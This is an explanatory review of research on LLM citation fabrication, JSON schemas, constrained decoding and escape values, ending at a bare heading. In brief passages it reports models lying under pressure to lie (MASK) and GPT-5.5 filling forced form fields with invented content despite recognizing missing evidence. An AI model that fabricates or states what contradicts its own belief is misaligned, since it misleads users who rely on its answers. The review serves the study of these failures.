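# Do required citations and structured formats reduce model fabrication or disguise it?

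## What counts as fabrication in a citation or a form

Large language models write by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. This sometimes produces an invented date, quotation or research finding that reads as fluently as the rest of the answer. Researchers usually call this hallucination, a word that also covers ordinary errors. Fabrication is a narrower term for content that a model asserts as fact without any basis in its input, a source or reliable knowledge.

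Developers who build software on these models often try to reduce fabrication by having the model cite a source for each claim or fill in a fixed form with named fields instead of writing free prose. Readers can then look up the citations, and a program can check the form.

### Where answers and citations come from

In closed-book generation, the model has no documents or search, so it answers from what it learned in training. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, tested four models this way, asking each to answer 144 academic questions with a paragraph and a reference list that gave each work's title, authors, venue, year and identifier. In grounded generation, the model answers from documents that a user supplies or a search system retrieves, and it usually cites them. The most common version is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG),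 in which software searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt.

In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers and counted 126 approaches that bring in outside evidence, against 25 that rely on the model's own knowledge. They also point out that RAG does not produce citations by itself. The retrieved passages inform the answer, but a developer still has to add a way to link sentences to sources.

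A model can write citations along with the text, putting a bracketed number after each sentence. The number usually points to a whole document, which *LAQuer* (2025) calls fairly coarse, so the reader still has to find the passage. Alternatively, the model can finish a draft and add citations in a second pass. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, citations written with the text scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the expected sources. Citations added afterwards scored 75% for correctness and covered 74% of the expected sources.

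A system can also have the model select quotations from the source first and then write only from those, so that each sentence's source is chosen before the sentence is written. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) proposed such a scheme and reported that its shorter attributions cut fact-checking time by almost half. *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends something similar for long documents. It also describes the reverse order, in which the model writes a draft, looks for a quotation to support each claim, and deletes the claims for which it finds none.

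### What a schema requires

Developers usually define a form in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values. The definition is a schema, a specification of the fields, types and allowed values an output must have. This one is for summarizing a customer's phone call:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "main_complaint": {"type": "string"},
   "sentiment": {"enum": ["positive", "neutral", "negative"]}},
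 "required": ["main_complaint", "sentiment"]
}
```

The complaint can be any text, but the sentiment must be one of three words, a closed list that programmers call an enum. The "required" line matters most for fabrication. According to the *object* page of JSON Schema's official reference, an output may omit any field that "required" does not list. Writing null, JSON's marker for an empty value, does not get around the rule, because null is a separate type and is invalid in a text field.

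Some services make every field required. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the guide to a feature that makes the company's models follow a schema, requires this. A developer who wants an optional field has to list null among its permitted types. Null serves as an escape value that lets the model decline to fill the field. The guide warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, which can cause hallucinations when the input is unrelated to it. Software can also enforce a schema by constrained decoding, which blocks every word fragment that would violate it.

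An escape value can also apply to a whole answer. The form in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) opens with a "decision" field that takes either "answer" or "abstain", where abstaining means saying that the available evidence does not settle the question.

### Four questions to ask of a citation

Suppose a model writes, "Night-shift nurses make 12% more medication errors than day-shift nurses (Harlow and Penn, 2019)." Both the finding and the reference are imaginary. A reviewer can ask four questions about the citation in order, and it can fail any of them after passing the earlier ones.

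| Question | What the reviewer might find | Name of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work exist? | Nobody ever wrote such a paper. | Fabricated reference |
| Are its details right? | The paper exists, but Harlow wrote it with Dunn, in 2016. | Corrupted reference |
| Does it support the statement? | The paper exists as cited, but it measured nurses' sleep and has no figures on errors. | Unsupported citation |
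| Did the model use it? | The paper does report 12%, but the model produced the figure from memory and picked the paper afterwards because its title fitted. | Unfaithful citation |

To decide whether a cited work exists, researchers compare the reference with database records and set a threshold for a match. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) searched three scholarly databases and classed references with low match scores as hallucinated. When a model with web search rechecked 75 of those, 8 turned out to be real. Zhao and colleagues labelled partial matches "unresolved". Human checkers reviewed 35 of these, judged 16 fabricated and 4 real, and could not settle the other 15. A published fabrication rate therefore depends partly on how strict the matching was, and it may include real papers whose titles were badly garbled.

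Missing or wrong details are far more common than invented ones, at least when the model can search. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for bibliography entries for 931 real papers. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field, but the models fabricated just 1.8% of the fields. Another 10.1% of the fields were missing, 3.5% were partly right, and 1.0% belonged to another paper or version.

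The line between a corrupted reference and a fabricated one is unclear. *CiteCheck* (2026), a system for detecting false citations, treats an error as minor if the reader can still recognize the paper, and as major if the title describes a different topic or the authors are entirely different. Under this rule, a citation with a correct link can still contain a major error, because its title may be invented. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, includes a harder case in which a citation combines one paper's authors with a second paper's title and a third paper's venue. Every part is real, but no such work exists, so "fabricated" is the better label.

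Checking only that a cited source exists can still miss most citation errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 legal norms that 15 models cited by number. Of these, 53.2% were correct and 1.6% did not exist. The remaining 45.2% were real norms that did not support the claim, so a reviewer who checked only for existence would have passed them.

A separate problem is that the finished text may not show whether the model used the source it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the capital of Germany as an example. A model that already knows the answer and one that gets it from a document both write "Berlin" and cite the same document. Wallat and colleagues call the first case post-rationalization, in which the model answers first and then attaches a source that appears to fit. The difference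 matters little in this example, but they worry more about law and medicine, where documents are complex and a reader may have trouble checking the support directly.

Software can be designed to prevent some kinds of fabricated citation. A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature that links answers to supplied documents, described its citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers". Such a guarantee rules out citations to documents that were not supplied, but it does not establish that the cited passage supports the sentence or that the model relied on that passage.

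### Three questions to ask of a form field

A value in a form should have a valid type, be correct, and be supported by the input. The "sentiment" field in the schema above can fail on each count. For example, "furious" has an invalid type because it is not on the list, while "negative" is valid but incorrect if the transcript shows a satisfied customer thanking the agent.

Suppose instead that nobody transcribed the call, and the input holds only a priority level and a count of earlier contacts. "Negative" is again a valid value, and it may even be true, since people who call for the fourth time are often annoyed. But the value is unsupported because the input contains nothing the customer said.

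A program can check the type on its own, and that is the only one of the three checks a schema performs. OpenAI says of its own feature that the outputs "can still contain mistakes". To check the backing, someone has to go back to the input, which is easier if each value comes with a passage. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* says to get this by asking for one line per field, with a citation on each line, and converting the lines into structured data afterwards. It adds that the service does not guarantee a value or a citation for every field, and that a prompt demanding only JSON may return few citations or none.

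### Mistakes, lies and fabrications

A false value does not show that a model was dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as agreement between a model's beliefs and the facts, and honesty as agreement between its statements and its beliefs. A "belief" here is the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions. A lie is a statement that contradicts this belief, made to get someone to accept it as true. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a football referee who passes on his linesmen's mistaken offside call is wrong but honest if he believes them.

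Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure to lie (−0.60). Better knowledge alone therefore does not reliably prevent false statements.

For most citations and form fields, nobody has measured what the model believed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. Fabrication is easier to establish than dishonesty because it depends on the available evidence, not on belief. For example, a model may have to fill in a form field with the sentiment of a transcript. If it misreads the transcript, the wrong value is a mistake that more careful reading would have prevented. If it has no transcript, any value it enters is a fabrication,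 even a correct guess, and abstaining would have prevented it. This is why Anthropic's guide advises developers to explicitly allow the model to say "I don't know".

### Two hypotheses and a fair test

People require citations and structured forms in the hope that a model will invent less if it must cite a source or fill in a precise field. These requirements may instead disguise fabrication, because an invented claim with a reference, or an invented value in a tidy field, looks as if someone had checked it.

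Required citations and structured formats can make a model fabricate less while also making readers less likely to notice the fabrications that remain. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers without citations contain an invention, and readers catch 6 of the 10. With citations, only 6 answers contain an invention, but readers check less carefully and catch 1. Fabrication has fallen by 40%, but the number of inventions readers miss has risen from 4 to 5. Structure might also make models invent more, in which case the disguise would add to the damage.

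When Zhao and colleagues told models to cite only work from a given span of years, at most 2.6% of references violated the limit. Yet the share of Claude Sonnet's references that the researchers could verify fell from 38% to 12%. A check of format and dates would have passed nearly all of these references, so it is plausible that such requirements disguise fabrication.

A test of what structure does must put the same questions to the same model with and without it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) does this for forms, changing only the answer format. In one set of inputs, a social media post shows counts of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, and the model must describe the public reaction. Any description is therefore a fabrication, so scoring the forms takes no judgement. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials in free prose, 0% with a form that offered an escape value,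 and 100% with a form that had required fields and no escape value. The prose answers show that the model could recognize the lack of evidence, so its filled-in forms look more like statements that contradict its own belief than like mistakes. Usman also ran a version with real replies to expose any model that scores well only by always abstaining.

Naser put questions to ten models without requesting references and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers, which he took as a sign that the request itself induces the fabrication. This is true of references, but almost trivially, because an answer without references cannot contain a fabricated one. It may still contain false statements, which Naser did not check for because his procedure verified only references. His parser was also stricter for these answers. It required at least two signs of a formal citation, such as an author and year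 plus a journal name, so it would not have counted a passing mention of "Smith (2019)". A fair comparison has to count both false statements and false references in answers with and without requested references, because otherwise a model that stopped citing sources but still made false claims would appear to have improved.

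## Why a demand for structure could reduce invention or cause it

When a model is asked for a reference or a completed form, its answer needs both the right format and the right content. Models learn the format far more reliably, which is the main reason to expect structure to cause invention. The main reason to expect less invention is that a structured task can also supply the content, for example when a system retrieves a document for the model to quote.

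### Models learn the form of a reference before its content

A model's training data contains millions of references, and nearly all of them list authors, a year, a title and a venue. Any particular reference may appear only a few times. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) gives an example of what can result. When asked for papers on a method of ranking customers by their purchases, GPT-4.1 produced a correctly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist. Two of the surnames came from one real paper, the opening of the title came from another, and the journal was real.

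Niimi then had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 were real papers with wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. He used a paper's citation count as a proxy for how often its reference appears in training data. Among the real papers, the similarity between the generated and true records correlated with the logarithm of the citation count (0.75). A fitted curve had its turning point at about 90 citations, and Niimi reports near-verbatim recall above roughly 1,200.

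The upper threshold is only a rough guide. Niimi took it from the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect records. His list of errors includes a paper with 12,218 citations that the model gave the wrong journal and year. He also found that GPT-4.1 blended famous papers with similar titles and authors.

Some parts of a reference are harder to recall than others. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references from nine models, each in JSON with five fields. Every model was least accurate on authors. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the strongest of the nine, got the authors right in 13% of them, the venue in 39%, the title in 40%, the year in 41% and the DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, in 54%. It got all five fields right in 8%.

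This seems to clash with Niimi's finding that the first author is among the earliest details a model recalls. The likely explanation is that he scored co-authors separately, and GPT-4.1 rarely got them right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. One wrong co-author can make the author list incorrect even when the first author is right.

Citation style made little difference to error rates. Chen and colleagues tried eight styles, including APA and IEEE, and the error rate in each field varied by less than four percentage points. This fits the theory, since changing the style changes only the form, which the models could already produce reliably.

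The number of references requested did affect accuracy. Mistral-Small, another of the nine models, got 53% of titles right when asked for 5 references and 34% when asked for 15. Across the models, the first two references were the most accurate, and errors rose sharply at the third and then levelled off. Models apparently start with the works they have memorized best, so an instruction such as "cite at least ten sources" pushes them towards works they have memorized poorly.

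Larger and newer models have memorized more. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, without search or a required format. They matched 78% of the references to real works when the model reasoned briefly and 85% when it reasoned at length. The details were correct in only 61% and 72%, respectively, so even a strong model names real papers more reliably than it gives their details.

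Kalai and Vempala (2023) do not think their theorem on unavoidable hallucination explains fabricated references. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* considers arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It proves that a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies of such facts must invent them at a rate close to the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If half of all lunch reports appear once, about half of the lunches the model describes will be invented. Kalai and Vempala argue that most references appear several times, because authors and indexes publicize papers. They suggest that models may simply lack the capacity to store them all, which would make the problem curable.

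### Looking for the neurons behind a false reference

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's internal activity whether a given field of a reference was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. A model's activity while it processes a reference can therefore carry a separate error signal for each field, though the signals were less separate in Mistral-Small, where the probes transferred better. This is a reason to offer an escape value in every field instead of one for the whole record.

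The researchers then identified between 30 and 224 neurons for each citation field, out of about 1.8 million, whose activity was associated with errors. Quadrupling the activity of the title neurons cut title accuracy from 76% to 5%. Switching them off raised it to 83%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 60%.

The evidence from the interventions that these neurons cause errors is weaker than the evidence from the probes that the model carries signs of them. Switching off a field's own neurons clearly improved titles and authors, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues worse. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. The advantage over switching off random neurons also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison,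 and quadrupling the activity of any 224 neurons might do damage.

### Tests that reward guessing

Poor recall explains why a model lacks the right details, but not why it writes wrong ones instead of leaving them out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers grade models. On most tests, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Guessing scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests also teach them to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

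They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question. A correct answer still earns one point and abstaining earns zero, but a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 if it answers, compared with zero if it abstains.

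A required field with no option for "unknown" is like an exam that does not allow blanks. Allowing blanks may not be enough if training has already taught the model to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction "If you know, just respond with DD-MM", and it gave three different wrong dates. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, but the model still invented 17 papers.

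The incentive argument is plausible, but it rests on the arithmetic of scoring and a review of tests. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules, so they do not show how much of the guessing comes from grading.

### What masking does to the probabilities

Constrained decoding can remove the option of abstaining altogether. Before each token (a word or word fragment), the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A parser, a program that tracks the output's place in the permitted format, works out which tokens the format allows. As *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, the software then prunes all the others. This is called masking. To make the remaining probabilities add up to one, the software divides each of them by their total:

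```
P_masked(token) = P(token) / (sum of P over all allowed tokens)
```

In this example with made-up numbers, a form asks for the sentiment of a customer's call, but the transcript is missing. The model assigns a probability of 0.92 to words that begin a refusal, such as "There is no transcript", and divides the other 0.08 among the three values the form accepts. In the last column of the table, the form also accepts "insufficient evidence", which accounts for 0.02 of the 0.92.

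| Next token | Before masking | Masked, no escape value | Masked, with escape value |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.01 | 12.5% | 10% |
| negative | 0.02 | 25% | 20% |
| mixed | 0.05 | 62.5% | 50% |
| insufficient evidence | 0.02 | blocked | 20% |
| other words that begin a refusal | 0.90 | blocked | blocked |

Without an escape value, the probability of "mixed" rises from 5% to 62.5%, although the model has no new information about the call. Before the mask was applied, almost all of the probability was on declining. With an escape value, the model declines only 20% of the time, because most of that probability was on prose words that the mask still blocks.

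The prompt can change this, so an escape value needs an explanation there as well as a place in the schema. Suppose the prompt tells the model that "insufficient evidence" is the right entry when the transcript is missing, and this moves half of the 0.92 onto that value. The escape value then holds 0.46 of an allowed total of 0.54, and the model outputs it 85% of the time.

A reader of the finished form sees the word "mixed" and cannot tell whether the mask blocked 92% of the model's probability or none of it. Software that recorded the blocked share could flag the field for review.

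### How masking distorts whole outputs

Masking can cause a second problem when an answer takes several tokens, because the software checks only whether a valid ending is possible, not whether it is likely. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* with strings of five binary digits. Their format accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1, for a total of 17 strings. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) takes the case of a model that gives all 17 the same probability, so 00000 should come up once in 17 times. But the mask allows either first digit, and the model is equally likely to start with 0 or 1. After a 0, the mask allows only more zeros, so 00000 comes up half the time.

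Park and colleagues saw the same effect in a real model. They told Mixtral, an open model, to write a binary string ending in 1. It did so about 90% of the time without the mask, but only 30% of the time with it.

In a form, this could turn an abstention into an answer. Take another invented case, in which a field accepts only "happy", "neutral" and "unhappy", but the model would most likely write "unknown". Suppose it starts with "un" 91% of the time, "neutral" 5% and "happy" 4%, and follows "un" with "known" 99% of the time and "happy" 1%. The mask allows "un", because "unhappy" is a valid value, and then blocks "known". The model therefore enters "unhappy" 91% of the time, although without the mask it would do so less than 1% of the time.

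Park and colleagues define the correct target as the model's own distribution over complete outputs, restricted to the valid ones:

```
Q(output) = P(output) / (sum of P over all valid outputs)
```

Under this rule "unhappy" would come up about 9% of the time. To reach the target one token at a time, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would then finish a valid output without constraints. Ordinary masking treats this chance as 1 whenever any valid ending exists. Calculating it exactly is impractical, so Park and colleagues estimate it by generating many outputs and using the invalid continuations they find to refine the estimate. On some tasks, 2,000 rounds brought little improvement. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes an older alternative, rejection sampling, in which software draws complete outputs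 and discards the invalid ones. This gives the right probabilities but wastes a lot of computation when valid outputs are rare.

Neither method would fix the error in the missing-transcript example. Each sentiment value there is a single token, so ordinary masking already matches the target, and "mixed" gets 62.5% either way. The error occurs because the list of valid outputs doesn't include a refusal. Better sampling can stop "unknown" from turning into "unhappy", but the model can't write "unknown" unless the schema is changed to allow it.

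### Following a schema without a mask

A developer can also describe the schema in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. The model can still break the format, for example by explaining in a sentence that the transcript is missing. This is inconvenient when software needs valid JSON, but it preserves a way to abstain that masking removes.

Better compliance may remove it too. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, using a JSON schema in the prompt and the instruction "All fields must be filled in." The request was hard to satisfy because many of the best-known papers in these areas appeared at conferences. The table compares each model's results with reasoning off or minimal to its results with reasoning turned up, using 250 records per condition.

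| Outcome | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper that was not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Papers that do not exist | 20 | 27 | 15 | 30 |
| Records with fully accurate details | 140 | 166 | 158 | 123 |

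With less reasoning, the models mostly broke the rule by naming real conference papers. With more reasoning, they broke it far less often but corrupted more references. In one case, a model attributed a well-known conference paper to an IEEE journal and made up a volume, issue and page range for it. This kind of error can be harder to catch than a wholly invented reference, because a search for the title finds a real paper.

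With reasoning, GPT-5.2 produced more records that were fully accurate, and its rise in invented papers was small enough to be chance. Gemini produced fewer fully accurate records and invented more papers. The experiment shows that a model can follow a demanding format more closely by changing facts it had right, but it cannot show that the schema caused the inventions, because every condition used the same schema.

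Masking and learned compliance also work together. *GrammarRL* (2026) trained models to produce good answers under a mask and improved their results by 9.8 points on average across three tasks. A mask has less to block if the model already puts most of its probability on valid outputs.

### How structure could reduce invention

A demand for structure could reduce invention if the model no longer has to rely on its poor memory for details. If a retrieval system puts a paper's record in the prompt, for example, the model can copy the co-authors' names instead of recalling them. Kalai and Vempala say their analysis supports having a model consult a database of facts as it writes, even if the database holds nothing beyond the training data. They also see no statistical reason why a model must invent when it works from a supplied document, since software could check each output against the document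 and discard those that fail. This assumes that the check is reliable and that the document contains the answer.

Requiring exact quotations narrows the model's choices further. A model can paraphrase a passage in countless ways, many of them wrong, but a ten-page document contains a limited number of passages to copy. A program can confirm an exact match, and a mask could block any quotation that does not appear in the text. The model could still choose a misleading passage or draw a false conclusion from a genuine one.

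It may also matter whether the model writes the quotation before or after the claim. Each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it, so a quotation written first can influence the claim, while one added afterwards may be chosen to justify what the model has already written. Quoting first may still not help, because the model may settle on an answer internally before it writes the quotation.

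Finally, structure gives developers something to reward. A page of unsourced prose is hard to grade automatically, but a program can look up a reference, compare a quotation with its source, or test whether a field is empty when the input lacks the answer. Training could then reward supported claims and penalize invented ones, which would reverse the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

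Whether a demand for structure reduces invention or causes it depends on what the reward measures. A reward that checks only whether a reference is well formed would train models to write convincing fakes. *GrammarRL* encountered a similar problem. Its reward combined how likely the output was given the input with how well the input could be reconstructed from the output. Either measure alone favoured degenerate outputs.

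### What each side predicts

The two theories lead to different expectations about what happens when a developer adds structure.

| Change | If structure causes invention | If structure reduces invention |
|---|---|---|
| Require references without supplying documents | The model adds false references, mostly to little-cited works and late in long lists. | The model drops claims for which it remembers no source. |
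| Supply documents and require citations to them | The cited documents exist, but the model attaches some of them to claims they do not support. | False claims become rarer, along with false references. |
| Require a field that the input cannot fill | The model invents a value, even where it would have declined in prose. | The model invents no more than it would in prose. |
| Add an escape value | The model seldom uses it unless the prompt explains it. | The model uses it whenever the evidence is missing. |
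| Ask for the quotation before the claim | Little changes, because the model picks a quotation to suit an answer it already favours. | Unsupported claims become rarer. |

Under both theories, structure helps when the right content is available to the model, so the choice of test questions can decide the result. An experiment will tend to favour structure if the documents always contain the answer, and to count against it if they never do.

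## Experiments that change the demand for citations

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. According to Naser, 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were to works that do not exist.

These figures measure how often a model invents references when asked for them. Every prompt included that request, so the figures cannot show its effect. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that removes or changes the request.

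### Asking for references and forbidding them

In the condition Naser calls "unprompted", the prompt told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references, and he found no formal references in their answers. This shows that the models obey an instruction not to cite, but not whether they would cite sources if the prompt didn't mention citations.

Two tests posed medical questions without requesting or forbidding citations. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine chatbots on surgical questions. ChatGPT-5 Think, Grok 4 and two Perplexity models consistently gave references without being asked, and Google Gemini did so in all but one answer. The other four, including the standard ChatGPT-5, gave none. When the prompt asked for references, all nine cited sources.

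*Sources of Truth* (2026) added "List your Sources." to questions about mental health. The average number of citations rose only from 16.6 to 19.9, and nearly all of the rise came from ChatGPT, which went from 27.3 to 37.2. Perplexity and Google's AI Overview cited about as many sources with the instruction as without it.

Naser's view that asking for citations induces fabricated references fits a bare model accessed through an API, as in his experiment. It fits many consumer products less well, because they cite by default and the user's request changes little.

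### What Naser's rates include

Naser asked models for references on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and collected 69,557. The share that failed his database check ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and was about 42% overall. He also reports failure rates of 74.1% for prompts that asked for recent work and 55.0% for prompts that asked for seminal work. Both are well above the overall rate, which is impossible if these two kinds of prompt produced all the references.

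The appendix may explain this, because it shows that Naser gave the models two tasks. The first asked the model to list at least eight papers from memory, and only these prompts mentioned "recent advances" or "influential" papers. The second asked it to pick five papers from a list in the prompt. The overall fabrication rate pools both tasks, and copying a title from a list is much easier than recalling one. Naser does not report separate rates, but the easier task probably lowers the overall rate.

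The number of references per model suggests the same thing. If the two tasks had equal numbers of prompts, a model that followed the instructions would produce about 4,850 references from memory and 3,030 from the lists, or roughly 7,900 in total. GPT-4o-mini produced 7,824, but GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 and GPT-5-nano only 3,293.

Naser suggests that these two models cite only when they are confident, which would explain their low failure rates. But most of their references may have come from the supplied lists, in which case 11.4% is a poor measure of GPT-5-mini's recall. The same doubt applies to his finding that OpenAI's failure rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini. His comparison of Anthropic's models is more reliable because both produced many references. The newer model, Haiku 4.5, had a higher failure rate than Haiku 3.5 (56.8% versus 48.8%).

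"Fabricated" is also too strong for many of these failures. When Naser accepted looser matches, the range shrank to 9.3–23.8%, and his counts then give an overall rate of about 17%. Only 6% of the original failures bore no detectable resemblance to an indexed work, and many of the rest are probably corrupted references to real works.

### Recent papers are the hardest to cite

Every model Naser tested failed more often on recent work than on seminal work, by 12 to 24 percentage points. This gap is more reliable than the overall rates because both kinds of prompt belong to the same task.

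Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect with a limit on publication years. They put their questions to four models under five sets of instructions. The baseline asked for five references. The year-window prompt added a range of permitted years ending in 2025, typically five years long. The survey prompt asked for a related-work summary in three or four categories with eight references. The non-disclosure prompt told the model not to claim access to memorized documents, as some commercial writing tools do. The last prompt combined all three constraints. The experiment yielded 17,443 references, and the table shows the share that matched a real work.

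| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5-14B | LLaMA 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Year window | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Non-disclosure | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| All three | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The models almost always kept to the permitted years, but the researchers classed 34.7% of Claude Sonnet's references as fabricated, up from 15.7%. Most of the rest were only partial matches.

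Other strict demands may not have this effect. The window made the request stricter, but it also pushed the models towards recent papers, which had had little time to appear in training data. A window around well-known papers from the 1990s might do little harm, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

The survey prompt asked for more references and more organization than the baseline, yet Claude Sonnet's share of real references rose by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 16). This suggests that the kind of request matters more than its size. Zhao and colleagues think the model had memorized enough real references to fill the longer list. Related-work summaries also call for a field's standard papers, which a model is most likely to have memorized. Under the same prompt, the share of real references from Qwen, a much weaker model, fell from 9% to 2%, and 55% of its references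 were fabricated. The advice to avoid long reference lists may therefore apply to some models and not others.

The non-disclosure prompt had a small effect, but one relevant to disguise. Models supplied fewer DOIs under it, although the prompt didn't mention DOIs, and LLaMA's rate fell by 11.4 percentage points. A DOI is the quickest way to check a reference, so the prompt made references harder to check.

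All five of these prompts asked for references. The experiment can therefore show which demands make references worse, but it cannot compare answers that have references with answers that don't.

### Valid JSON with invalid references

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of references in a fixed format. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and extracted 331,809 from the answers. The prompt required JSON with exactly 10, 20 or 30 references. It allowed null for a missing link or DOI, but a model that could produce only seven real references had no valid way to return just seven.

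The table shows seven of the models. A reference counts as invalid if its title does not closely match that of any work the researchers' software could find. The last two columns split the invalid share by whether the researchers had switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Valid JSON | Invalid references | Without search | With search and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 97.7% | 14.2% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
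| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.9% | 50.9% | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.8% | 59.5% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99.0% | 80.0% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 62.9% | 94.9% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

Among models that handle JSON well, you can tell almost nothing about whether the references are valid from how well the output is formatted. Grok 4 Fast formatted its output better than DeepSeek, but its share of invalid references was more than five times as high. In the area of artificial intelligence, all of Grok's references were invalid. Xu and colleagues found that Grok had combined parts of the example papers in their prompt to make most of these references, so the failure was partly due to the prompt.

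The check covers only titles, so it passes a citation that has a real title but the wrong authors. It would miss many of the errors that Chen and colleagues found when they scored each field separately.

The number of references requested had no consistent effect. This may be compatible with the drop that Chen and colleagues saw in longer lists, because most of that drop occurred by the third reference and the smallest request here was for ten.

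The trend by publication year agrees with the experiments on recent work. The share of invalid references was 28% for those dated 2000 and 99% for those dated 2025. All three studies find the same weakness with different models and prompts.

The absolute rates differ between the two studies. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 28.9% invalid references in Naser's study and 14.2% in this one, while Llama 4 Maverick rose from 33.5% to 45.8%. The studies used different topics, prompts and matching rules, so a single percentage for how often a model invents references means little without those details.

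### Search helps only if the model uses it

Averaged over the 13 models in the table, the invalid share rose slightly with search and reasoning, from 52.7% to 54.8%, and nine models changed by less than one point. This is puzzling, because a model that looked up each paper should make far fewer errors. Rao and Callison-Burch's models, which did have web search, fabricated under 2% of the fields in their bibliography entries, although the researchers had chosen real papers in advance.

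Xu and colleagues controlled search through a third-party service that connects to many vendors' models, and they warn that its settings may not match each vendor's own search system. They also switched search and reasoning on together, so the test cannot separate their effects. The differences were tiny, which may simply mean that many of the models seldom searched.

In *NitiBench+* (November 2026), Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot gave 33 models the facts of 500 decided Thai cases and asked for the verdict, the reasoning and the applicable sections of law. The models answered once from memory and once with a tool for searching the statutes. With the tool available, the 13 proprietary models cited almost no nonexistent sections. Qwen3-8B never called the tool, and 19.2% of the sections it cited did not exist.

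Academic search tools such as Elicit, Consensus and Scite Assistant, which retrieve a paper before they cite it, also seem almost never to invent references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, concludes this from the literature, his own test and the tools' design. He adds that the cited paper may still not support the claim.

### The newest models rarely invent a statute

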